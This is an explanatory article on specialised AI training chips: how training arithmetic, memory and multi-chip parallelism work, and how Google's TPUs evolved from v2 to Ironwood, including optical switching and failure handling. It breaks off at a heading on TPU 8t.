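# Specialised AI training chips and the pace of frontier model development

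## What a training chip has to do

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, of which the largest models have a trillion or more, until the network does its task well. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are far too slow for the arithmetic this requires, so developers use accelerators, which are processors that do it much faster. A training chip is an accelerator designed mainly or only for training. Google was an early developer of training chips, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) dates the company's first training machine to 2017. That was a year after Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which could only run finished models. Amazon, Tesla, Cerebras and Huawei later built their own training chips. The GPU, a more general processor sold chiefly by Nvidia, is still the default for training.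 GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

Jouppi and colleagues estimate that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and deploy. New models appear every few months. How much that gap matters depends on which parts of the chip's work stay the same from one model to the next.

### One training step

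A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Nearly all of today's large models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both blocks mostly multiply the tokens' numbers by matrices of parameters called weights.

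Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of text, often millions of tokens, through every layer to predict each next token. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally, in the weight update, the optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes) shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

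*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, simplifies a layer to two weight matrices to show where the arithmetic goes. The forward pass takes two matrix multiplications, one per matrix, and the backward pass takes four, two per matrix. In the backward pass, one multiplication combines the layer's earlier input with the error signal from the layer above to give the gradient of the weights. The other carries the error signal back through the matrix so that the layer below can compute its own gradients. The other operations in a layer, such as normalisation, process each number only a few times and add little arithmetic.

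Nearly all of the arithmetic is therefore matrix multiplication, but it takes up a smaller share of the running time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Nvidia, 2026) reports that it took about 70% of execution time in Meta's Llama 3 405B and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a sparser design. The rest of the time went on small operations, moving data and waiting.

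### Estimating the arithmetic of a run

In the forward pass each token meets each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs twice as much. So, to a good approximation:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used this count. The same count gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

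The formula leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the text's length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, puts the ratio of this compute to the rest at about T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in a sequence and D is the length of the list that represents each token. With D around 8,000, the two are equal only at about 64,000 tokens. At ordinary lengths the error is small. For two Llama 2 models reading 4,096 tokens at a time, a fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 13% above the formula's.

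For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula must count only the parameters used for each token. Such a model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so using the total would overstate the arithmetic by a factor of 18. The chips must still store every expert, synchronise its gradients and update its weights. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report that throughput fell in their early tests as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

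Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula either, for a different reason. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning post-training, the model generates attempts at a task, a checker or another model scores them, and the optimiser uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating an attempt is inference, which means running the model to produce outputs, and takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on the attempt takes the usual 6. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) both add these to get 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and the second uses 10 when a frozen reference copy of the model also has to process each attempt.

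Even the multiple of 8 is right only if the trainer uses every attempt, and often it doesn't. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem and drops the whole group if they all score the same, because there is then nothing to learn from the comparison. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes one such run, in which generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%. Those shares imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation, prompts included, for every token it trained on. Reinforcement learning therefore has no fixed multiple, and an estimate has to count the tokens processed in generation and in training separately.

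### Number formats and memory

A number format sets how many bits store each number and how those bits are divided. How much a chip can hold and how fast it can calculate depend on this format. One bit gives the sign, some form an exponent that sets the range, and the rest form a fraction that sets the precision. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. Google chose BF16 for TPU v2. It has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, so it keeps the range of FP32 in half the space but is less precise. The wide range suits training, where gradients can be extremely small. The chip multiplies in BF16 and adds up the results in FP32 so that rounding errors do not pile up. Newer chips also offer the 8-bit format FP8 and the 4-bit format FP4.

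Training requires storing several numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual accounting, which assumes 16-bit arithmetic and Adam, the most common optimiser. Adam tracks two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient (momentum) and one of its square (variance).

| Stored for each parameter | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the arithmetic | 16 | 2 |
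| Gradient | 16 | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight | 32 | 4 |
| Momentum | 32 | 4 |
| Variance | 32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training keeps a more precise copy of each weight because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit value. At 16 bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 16 terabytes during training. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 GiB of main memory (about 206 billion bytes), so holding them takes 78 chips before anything else is stored. Running the same model requires only the 2-byte weights, which could fit on ten chips.

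Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and real runs vary. Nvidia's figures for Llama 3 405B come to 18 bytes because they assume gradients are kept in FP32. *Motif 3* (2026) describes Muon, a newer optimiser that keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. That would reduce the 16 bytes to 12 if the remaining average stays in FP32.

Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them again. Inference can discard most of them immediately, but in training they often take up more memory than anything else. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, Nvidia counts 36.4 GB per GPU for weights and gradients, 32.1 GB for the optimiser and 131 GB for activations. An H100, Nvidia's main training GPU of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB in total. The standard remedy is to discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. When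 Tao and colleagues did this for every block, peak memory fell by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. Engineers can do better by recomputing only results that are large but quick to recompute. Nvidia saved 42.4 GB per GPU on DeepSeek-V3 this way, and says the technique adds less than 5% to the arithmetic.

Most of this data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. The processor carries a little SRAM, which is much faster but takes up chip area. Ironwood has about 1,500 times as much HBM as it has SRAM in its main on-chip store. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of HBM. The other designs can be read as variations on this plan or attempts to avoid it. Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. According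 to Patel and Singh, one access to off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed.

### Arithmetic against memory traffic

A chip with fast multipliers and slow memory spends its time waiting. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* sets out the usual test, the roofline rule. Take a piece of work and find two times:

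time for arithmetic = FLOP ÷ the chip's peak FLOPS

time for data = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

FLOPS here means floating-point operations per second, and a chip's peak FLOPS is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. A good program moves data while it calculates, so the slower of the two determines how long it takes. A computation's arithmetic intensity is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs per byte of data it moves. To keep the multipliers busy, this must be at least the chip's peak FLOPS divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. In BF16, that threshold is about 240 FLOP per byte for Google's TPU v5e, about 300 for the H100 and, based on its published figures, about 316 for Ironwood.

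Multiplying a batch of B tokens by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns takes 2BDF FLOP. In BF16 the chip moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, and when B is much smaller than D and F, the weights (2DF bytes) make up nearly all of that. The intensity is then about B FLOP per byte, so a chip needs to process a few hundred tokens each time it loads the weights. Training batches are easily large enough. For example, a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, spread over 128 GPUs, gives each GPU about 16,000 tokens. Switching to 8-bit numbers barely changes the threshold, because the chip's peak FLOP/s doubles and the number of bytes halves.

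Inference has two phases, and only the first resembles training. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so each load of the weights serves many tokens. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for each one. With a single user, B is 1, and a chip that needs an intensity of 300 to reach its peak runs at a third of one percent of it. Serving many users together spreads each load of the weights across them, but every conversation still needs its own key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that attention uses. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes 42.9 GB for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, compared with 140 GB for the weights. An inference chip therefore needs high bandwidth and a quick response for each user, whereas pre-training has no user waiting and only the total throughput matters.

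Reinforcement learning adds decode, the slow phase of inference, to training. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements in which generating the attempts took from roughly 70% to over 90% of each step's time. Their own tests gave 49%, rising to 58% with longer chains of reasoning. Some of that time goes to waiting on memory during decode, and some to chips sitting idle until the longest attempt finishes. The share varies a great deal with the task, but even the lowest figure here is about half, and a chip balanced for pre-training alone would be inefficient during that time.

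### Splitting the work over many chips

Seventy-eight Ironwood chips could hold a trillion parameters, but they would take decades to complete a frontier training run, so developers use thousands. Developers can divide a model among the chips in several ways, and large runs combine most of these methods.

Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of the step, the chips sum their gradients in a collective operation and all make the same update. A full copy of a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so fully sharded data parallelism is now common. Each chip keeps only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state, and fetches each layer's weights just before using them. Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced the idea under the name ZeRO, showed that 1,024 GPUs could hold the 16 terabytes a trillion-parameter model needs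 for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, at 16 GB each.

The roofline rule also applies to the links between chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. For TPU v5p, How To Scale Your Model finds that data parallelism needs a batch of about 2,550 tokens per chip for communication to take no longer than computation, or about 850 if the chips can use the links in all three directions of the network. Developers cannot keep enlarging the batch to reach these figures, because beyond some size extra examples teach the model little.

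Tensor parallelism cuts the individual weight matrices into pieces. Each chip computes part of every layer's result, and the chips must exchange activations in every layer before any of them can go on, so this works only over very fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the layers and passes small portions of the batch from one to the next like an assembly line. It needs little communication, but chips stand idle while the line fills and empties. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, and each token travels to its experts and back. In DeepSeek-V3 that travel can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimises it. (Long texts add context parallelism, which divides the sequence itself.)

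Nvidia advises keeping tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest dedicated links, and using pipeline and data parallelism between domains. On many Nvidia systems the domain is 8 GPUs. Google calls its domain a pod, and an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips. Domain size therefore strongly affects which models a machine can train efficiently, but a table of single-chip speeds doesn't include it.

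### From peak performance to days of training

No training run reaches its chips' peak performance. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, which by convention excludes recomputing activations. In its benchmarks of TPU v4, Google listed 32 to 39% for earlier runs on Nvidia's A100 GPUs, 46% for its own PaLM model and 44 to 56% for tests on TPU v4. High utilisation is harder to reach with mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia's engineers got 320 trillion FLOPS out of each H100 in BF16 when training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, or 32% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion.

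All the chips in a training run work in step, so one broken chip can halt thousands, and the run then restarts from its last saved state. Such failures disrupt inference much less because separate copies of a model run independently. Goodput is the share of total time in which a training run makes real progress. Jouppi and colleagues report goodput of 93% for Google's Gemini 2.5, which trained across several pods of 8,960 chips, and 97% for the earlier and smaller Gemini 1.0.

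By the formula, training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on nearly 17 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. An Ironwood pod has a peak of 21.3 exaFLOPS in BF16 (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). At 40% utilisation, it does 8.52 × 10^18 useful operations per second and finishes the run in about 136 days, while the 78 chips that could just hold the model would need 44 years. With goodput at 93%, the pod takes 146 days.

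FP8 doubles the pod's peak to 42.5 exaFLOPS, which would cut the run from 136 days to about 68 if utilisation stayed at 40%. Utilisation would probably fall, though, because only the matrix multiplications run at the doubled speed. In Nvidia's tests on its GB200 system, switching from BF16 to an 8-bit format raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V3 by only 22%. A gain of that size would shorten the run to 111 days.

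### Designed for training, or used for it

Very few chips have been made only for training. The five TPU generations that Jouppi and colleagues describe as training machines have also served Google's finished models, and the H100 is a general accelerator that many companies have used for training. The fact that a famous model was trained on a chip is therefore little evidence of what the chip's designers intended. Better evidence is a design with large HBM, fast links to thousands of other chips, and hardware that catches faults during a run. Google has at times separated training from inference more sharply, designing TPU v1 and TPU v4 lite for inference and focusing its sixth generation, Trillium, on it too.

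The overlap between training and inference chips makes sense because prefill is the same computation as the forward pass of training, and reinforcement learning needs decode as well. Chips also outlast training runs. Google spreads the carbon emissions from making a TPU over a six-year working life, while the run worked out above takes under five months, so the owner of a training chip needs other work for it.

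## Google's TPUs from v2 to Ironwood

Google started work on its first training chip in late 2014, while TPU v1 was still being manufactured. Jouppi recalled in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that training had come to limit how many models the company could produce. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a single TPU v2 would take 60 to 400 days to train the models Google used in its products, so the team designed a 256-chip supercomputer and the chip for it together. The machine entered service in May 2017. To build it that quickly, the designers invented as little as they could. They started with a kind of vector processor that compiler writers had understood for decades, then added matrix multiplication and fast links.

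Four more training generations followed: TPU v3, v4, v5p and Ironwood. The technical account below comes almost entirely from Google's engineers, and most of their figures are for peak performance.

### Inside a TPU v2 core

A TPU v2 chip has two identical cores, which Google calls TensorCores. Jouppi and colleagues describe this number as a compromise, because signals take too long to cross one very large core and software has difficulty coordinating many tiny ones. Each core has a scalar unit, a vector unit, a matrix unit and 16 MiB of fast SRAM.

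The scalar unit runs the program. It fetches one long, 322-bit instruction word at a time, with separate slots for the different parts of the core. Norrie and colleagues list two slots for the scalar unit, four for the vector unit, two for moving data into and out of the matrix unit, and one for miscellaneous tasks. The scalar unit carries out its own part and passes the rest to the other units. An ordinary CPU uses a great deal of circuitry to work out, as the program runs, which instructions can run at the same time. For the TPU, a compiler called XLA decides this in advance, when it translates the model's code into instructions.

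The vector unit handles 1,024 numbers at once, in 128 lanes of eight. It does normalisation and the other operations in a layer that aren't matrix multiplication. It also sends data to the matrix unit and collects the results.

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of 128 × 128 cells that each contain a multiplier and an adder. Data move through the grid in step, from each cell to its neighbour. Each of the 16,384 cells does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so a core performs 32,768 operations per cycle. The chip has two cores, so its peak of 46 trillion FLOPS implies a clock of about 700 MHz.

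TPUs use a systolic array mainly to save energy. In a CPU, control circuits and memory and register accesses use far more energy than the arithmetic itself, and Jouppi estimates that a systolic array cuts this overhead more than tenfold. Each number that enters the TPU v2's array is used in 128 multiplications without being read from memory again.

A larger grid reuses each number more often but is harder to fill. Norrie and colleagues compared three ways of building the same peak performance. Four 128 × 128 grids reached 1.6 times the utilisation of one 256 × 256 grid, because many of the matrices in the models of the time were too small for the large one. Sixteen 64 × 64 grids did only slightly better, at 1.7 times, and halved the reuse again. (Google has since gone back to larger grids. Trillium's are 256 × 256.)

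A TPU program controls what is stored in the core's SRAM, called VMEM, whereas a CPU's caches automatically keep copies of recently used data in case the program needs them again. The TPU program orders every transfer between HBM and VMEM, and a separate unit copies the data by direct memory access (DMA) while the core does other work. The unit sets a flag when it finishes, and the program can wait for that flag before using the data. This puts more work on the compiler, but once data are in VMEM the timing is predictable, which the compiler needs to fill its long instruction words well.

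### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Suppose a layer running on one core multiplies a matrix of 4,096 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, with both in BF16. Each matrix takes up 32 MiB, twice the size of the core's VMEM, so the compiler splits them into smaller pieces. The weight matrix becomes 1,024 tiles of 128 × 128.

1. The DMA unit copies one weight tile from HBM to VMEM, along with the matching strip of activations (128 numbers from each of the 4,096 tokens), and sets its flag.
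2. The vector unit pushes the weight tile into the grid. Each cell keeps one weight.
3. The vector unit feeds in the activations, 128 numbers from one token per cycle. Each cell multiplies the activation passing through it by its own weight, adds the sum arriving from the cell above and passes the new sum down. The multiplication is in BF16 and the addition in FP32.
4. For each token, 128 sums come out at the bottom of the grid. Each covers only 128 of the 4,096 terms it needs, so the core adds up the results from 32 tiles to get a finished value.
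5. The core converts the finished values to BF16, and the DMA unit writes them back to HBM.

*How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, explains that the next weights can load while the current activations are still passing through the grid, so after a short initial delay the grid does not have to stop.

Sending 4,096 tokens through 1,024 tiles takes about 4.2 million cycles, or 6 milliseconds. In that time the core could move 2.1 GB using its half of the chip's memory bandwidth. The three matrices total only 0.1 GB, so the core has plenty of time to read some tiles more than once. With only 32 tokens, the arithmetic would take about 0.05 milliseconds but reading the weights would take about 0.1, so the grid would be idle half the time. By the roofline rule, TPU v2 needs to process about 66 tokens each time it loads the weights to keep the grid busy.

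### SparseCore and the links between chips

Google's models for choosing advertisements and videos rely on embeddings rather than mainly on large matrix multiplications. Embeddings are tables with a list of numbers for each item. A table might have 80,000 rows, one per word, with 100 numbers in each. Each training example uses only a few scattered rows, and the tables are so large that Google spreads them over many chips. Looking up rows involves little arithmetic and many small, irregular memory accesses, which the matrix unit handles poorly.

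Every training TPU therefore has a second kind of processor, the SparseCore, which fetches and updates these rows. Google kept it secret until *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) described it. It uses about 5% of the chip's area and 5% of its power. TPU v4 ran one production model five to seven times slower when the team put the model's embeddings in the host computers' memory and did not use the SparseCores.

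As Transformers displaced other models at Google, the company also began using the SparseCores for collective operations, such as summing gradients across chips. In its tuning advice for Ironwood, Google Cloud advises users to move these operations to the SparseCores so that the TensorCores can keep computing.

TPU v2 chips exchange data over four direct links, each carrying 62 GB per second in each direction. Each chip has a router that forwards traffic between chips, so a pod needs no separate switches for this traffic. A pod's 256 chips form a 2D torus, a 16 × 16 grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. The rings halve the greatest distance between any two chips. A program sends data to another chip with the same kind of DMA transfer it uses for its own chip's HBM, but it can only write to the other chip's memory.

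TPU v4 moved to six links per chip and a 3D torus, which has more links between the two halves of the machine than a 2D torus of the same size. The number of these links limits how fast every chip can exchange data with every other. With 4,096 chips, a 64 × 64 torus has 128 of them, and a 16 × 16 × 16 torus has 512.

### Five generations

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
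|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak per chip (trillion FLOPS) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| FP8 peak per chip (trillion FLOPS) | none | none | none | 459 | 4,614 |
| HBM per chip (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Links per chip × GB/s each way | 4 × 62 | 4 × 70 | 6 × 50 | 6 × 100 | 6 × 100 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |

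The figures come from Jouppi and colleagues, though the 2023 paper on TPU v4 gives 2020 as that chip's deployment date. TPU v5p gains no speed from FP8. Patel and Singh note that Ironwood is the first TPU with native FP8 arithmetic.

Google gained a lot of performance from a small redesign in TPU v3. Most of the team was still busy getting TPU v2 to work, so the engineers changed little of the logic. They added a second matrix unit to each core, raised the clock speed and memory bandwidth by about 30%, doubled the memory capacity and switched to liquid cooling. The TPU v3 pod came a year after the TPU v2 pod and had four times as many chips and about ten times the peak performance.

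Jouppi and colleagues argue that the TPU's design has stayed essentially the same from v2 to Ironwood, and that their diagram of TPU v2 still fits Ironwood, although its parts have become larger and more numerous. The vector registers doubled in both dimensions, and Ironwood's instruction words are more than 50% wider than TPU v2's. Google can widen the instructions freely because it recompiles its programs for each generation, whereas a new CPU usually has to run old programs unchanged. Jouppi and colleagues say the stable design lets Google reuse its compiler work and have tuned models ready when a new TPU arrives.

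The claim holds for the diagram, but the way software treats the cores has changed twice. On TPU v2 and v3, each core had its own memory and software treated it as a separate device. On TPU v4 and v5p, software could treat the two cores as one large core with shared memory. Ironwood returned to two separate devices per chip. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes two chiplets (smaller chips joined in one package), each with one TensorCore, two SparseCores and 96 GiB of HBM. The connection between them is six times as fast as a link to another chip. Google Cloud says that the split makes the chip cheaper to manufacture and that existing models need only minimal changes.

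The chips' compute, memory and interconnect have also improved at very different rates. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, peak BF16 throughput per chip rose 50-fold, HBM bandwidth tenfold, VMEM capacity fourfold and total link bandwidth only 2.4-fold. Because compute has outgrown HBM bandwidth, the chip must now process about 316 tokens each time it loads the weights to keep its multipliers busy, up from about 66. Training batches are large enough for that, but decode batches in reinforcement learning often aren't.

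The links between chips matter more for pre-training. Ironwood's links are no faster than TPU v5p's, although the chip does five times as much BF16 arithmetic. Data parallelism therefore needs nearly 4,300 tokens per chip on Ironwood, compared with about 850 on TPU v5p. A full Ironwood pod needs a batch of 39 million tokens, compared with under 8 million for a full TPU v5p pod. A developer who wants a smaller batch must also divide the model itself among the chips.

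Google designed Ironwood for inference as well as training. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) describe its arithmetic as suited to large-scale pre-training and its memory as optimised for serving reasoning models. Patel and Singh see the chip as a turn towards inference, and Google has since made separate chips for training and inference in its eighth generation.

### Where the 3,600-fold gain came from

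An Ironwood pod has a peak of 42.5 exaFLOPS and a TPU v2 pod about 0.0118, a gain of roughly 3,600 times in eight years. Jouppi and colleagues also give the relative power and efficiency of the pods, so the gain can be split into three factors:

36 times more chips × about 3.4 times more power per chip × about 29 times more performance per watt ≈ 3,600

Power here means thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling must be able to remove. Patel and Singh put an Ironwood chip at roughly 600 watts, or about 5.5 megawatts for the chips in a pod.

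Part of the third factor comes from the number format, because the comparison uses FP8 for Ironwood and BF16 for TPU v2. With both chips in BF16, performance per watt rose about 15-fold and pod performance about 1,800-fold. Developers who can train in FP8 do benefit from it, but that gain comes from using fewer bits per number rather than from a faster multiplier. Google can't repeat it many times, since each halving leaves fewer bits to remove.

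The 3,600-fold rise is about 2.8-fold a year, or 2.6-fold in BF16 alone. The paper's text gives a growth rate of "nearly 100%" a year, which doesn't match its table, because doubling every year for eight years would give only a 256-fold gain.

From 2017 to 2023, the gain came from both larger pods, with 35 times as many chips, and faster chips, each with ten times the performance. Almost all of the gain from 2023 to 2025 came from faster chips, as the number per pod rose by only 3% while each chip became another ten times faster in FP8, or five times in BF16. Performance per watt rose about fivefold in the first period and five- to sixfold in the second, with FP8 accounting for half of the later increase.

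TPU v3 was made on a 16-nanometre process and TPU v4 on a 7-nanometre one. The 2023 paper attributes about 40% of the improvement in performance per watt from v3 to v4 to the newer process and the rest to design. Jouppi and colleagues present the TPUs' whole record as a reply to the "accelerator wall", the argument that further gains in specialised chips soon come to depend mostly on better manufacturing.

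Peak performance figures can overstate a new chip's practical gains. From TPU v3 to v4, the two closely matched, with peak performance rising 2.2-fold and Google's production applications running 2.1 times faster. The comparison is less clear for Ironwood. Jouppi and colleagues measure compute carbon intensity, which is the greenhouse gas emissions from electricity use and hardware manufacture for each operation a chip actually carries out. Electricity emissions per operation fell about 3.7-fold from TPU v5p to Ironwood. If both chips used equally clean power, useful work per watt also rose about 3.7-fold, much less than the 5.6-fold rise in peak performance per watt.

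The same measure gives a rough estimate of a training run's emissions. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have emitted about 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at TPU v5p's rate of 265 grams per 10^18 FLOP.

A pod's peak performance also doesn't measure how many pods a company owns or uses in one training run. Pod performance rose 2.8-fold a year because Google both improved its chips and connected more of them with fast links in each pod. A developer can add compute by joining several pods, as Google has done since the first Gemini models.

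### Cubes, switches and spares

It is difficult to keep every chip working in a machine that has several thousand. Every four TPUs depend on one host computer, and an Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all of them would be working only about 10% of the time. A network with fixed wiring would therefore have missing chips about 90% of the time.

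With TPU v4, Google began building pods from blocks that it can rearrange. Each block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fits in one rack with its 16 hosts. The 144 links inside the cube are electrical. In an Ironwood rack, 64 of them are traces on circuit boards and 80 are copper cables (Makhija, *TPU Rack Overview*, 2025). Each of the cube's six faces has another 16 links, and these 96 outer links are optical fibres.

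The fibres lead to optical circuit switches, where tiny mirrors tilt to send light from one fibre into another and can change the connection within milliseconds. The switch never turns the light into an electrical signal or reads the data, so it uses very little power and does not limit the speed of the link. However, it can only join fibres in pairs, whereas an ordinary network switch directs each packet separately.

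For a ring to close, the links on opposite faces of a cube must go to the same switch. Each cube's 96 fibres therefore form 48 pairs, one for each of the 48 switches in a TPU v4 pod. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for two fibres from each of 64 cubes, which gives the pod its 4,096 chips. With the same layout, an Ironwood pod's 144 cubes would need 288 ports on each switch, more than TPU v4's switches have. TPU v4's optical system, including fibres and switches, accounted for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power.

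Operators give each job a slice, a group of chips wired together for that job. On TPU v3, a 128-chip slice needed 128 idle chips next to one another. With the optical switches, a slice of that size can use any two healthy 64-chip cubes in the pod. If a cube fails, the control software redirects the light around it and connects a spare (Gupta and Krishnan, *From silicon to softmax*, 2025).

Suppose each host in a TPU v4 pod is available 99% of the time. A fixed block of 1,024 chips depends on 256 hosts, which are all available only about 8% of the time. A single cube depends on 16 hosts, which are all available about 85% of the time, so on average around 54 of the pod's 64 cubes are usable. That is enough for three slices of 1,024 chips, or 75% of the pod. Jouppi and colleagues reported the same 75% for slices of this size in 2023.

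The need for spares also explains why an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, when most computer systems come in powers of two. Four slices of 2,048 chips, a popular size, use 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, and the other 16 can replace broken ones.

Cubes also let Google bring a new machine into use sooner. Nobody could use a TPU v3 pod until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late component delayed the whole pod. Since TPU v4, each rack has entered service as soon as its own 64 chips and cables were ready. This shortens the last stage of the design cycle, from manufacture to first use, without changing the chip.

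The switches can also change the shape of a slice to suit how a developer has divided a model. A slice of 512 chips can be a cube of 8 × 8 × 8 or a long block of 4 × 4 × 32, which may suit pipeline parallelism better. In one test on a 512-chip slice, an automated search over shapes and ways of splitting a language model found a combination 2.3 times as fast as a novice's choice. For GPT-3's pre-training, the search found a combination 1.2 times as fast as an expert's choice. The search varied the shape and the split together, so only part of these gains came from the switches.

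Most jobs don't need a whole pod. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 29% of the TPU v4 slices in use were smaller than a cube, and only 8% had 2,048 chips or more. The largest runs need several pods, which Google connects through its ordinary data-centre network. On Ironwood, this network provides 12.5 GB per second for each chip, compared with 600 GB per second in each direction over the chip's six dedicated links. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPU v4 pods in several data centres. It divided the model among the chips within each pod and used data parallelism between pods, so that only gradients had to cross the slower network.

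Synchronised training also strains the electricity supply, because thousands of chips go idle together when a run pauses and start again together when it resumes. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe power swings of megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds, and say that Ironwood has hardware and software features to smooth them. Makhija adds that an Ironwood rack can cap its own power in under 15 milliseconds.

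### Failures during a run

After a failure, a run normally restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. Checkpoints of very large models are slow to save and reload.

Google's engineers kept extra copies of the model's state in the machines' memory when training the first Gemini models. Under data parallelism, several groups of chips hold the same model, so a group that failed could recover directly from an intact one. Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini* (2023) that goodput on its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%.

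Gemini 2.5 trained on several pods of TPU v5p, and hardware failures interrupted the run multiple times an hour. In earlier systems, each interruption meant waiting ten minutes or more for healthy replacement machines. At three interruptions an hour, that would have wasted half the run. The new software dropped the failed slice of TPUs and continued training on the rest at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered. Each reconfiguration took only tens of seconds.

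*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Half of the remaining time went on these changes of configuration and half on rare cases in which the method failed. Jouppi and colleagues quote this figure as 93% goodput, but it is not quite comparable with the 97% for Gemini 1.0, which counted only time spent on useful new steps. About 4.5% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or went back over earlier work while engineers debugged the model. Excluding these leaves about 89%. The gap between the two runs is therefore wider than the usual figures suggest, although debugging a model is not a fault of the hardware.

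In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without any sign of an error. The cause may be a small manufacturing defect or ageing, and the error may appear only at certain temperatures or with certain data. Because the chips pool their gradients, one bad result can spread to every copy of the model. Jouppi calls a chip's outright failure "a good option" by comparison, because the operators then know they have to go back to a checkpoint.

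The Gemini team expected silent data corruption to affect Gemini Ultra's training every week or two. Its main defence was to make the whole system deterministic, so that repeating a step with the same inputs should give exactly the same result. If the result differs, some hardware is faulty.

On earlier large runs, engineers sometimes needed many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to redo many steps. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums of the intermediate results from each chip. This usually identified a bad chip within minutes. The software repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats (about one in 6,700 of all steps) revealed genuine corruption.

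Ironwood moves some of this checking into the chip. Its matrix unit has a built-in self-test that runs test patterns during manufacture, before the chip goes into service and from time to time afterwards. The vector unit's hardware replay feature repeats random samples of its work on different lanes, using instruction slots that would otherwise be empty. If the two results differ, the chip is defective. Jouppi and colleagues say that replay does not reduce performance and has found faulty chips that every other test had missed. Replay checks only the vector unit, so Google still depends on the self-test and on software that repeats suspicious steps to check the matrix unit, which does nearly all of the arithmetic.

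## TPU 8t: Google's separate chip for training

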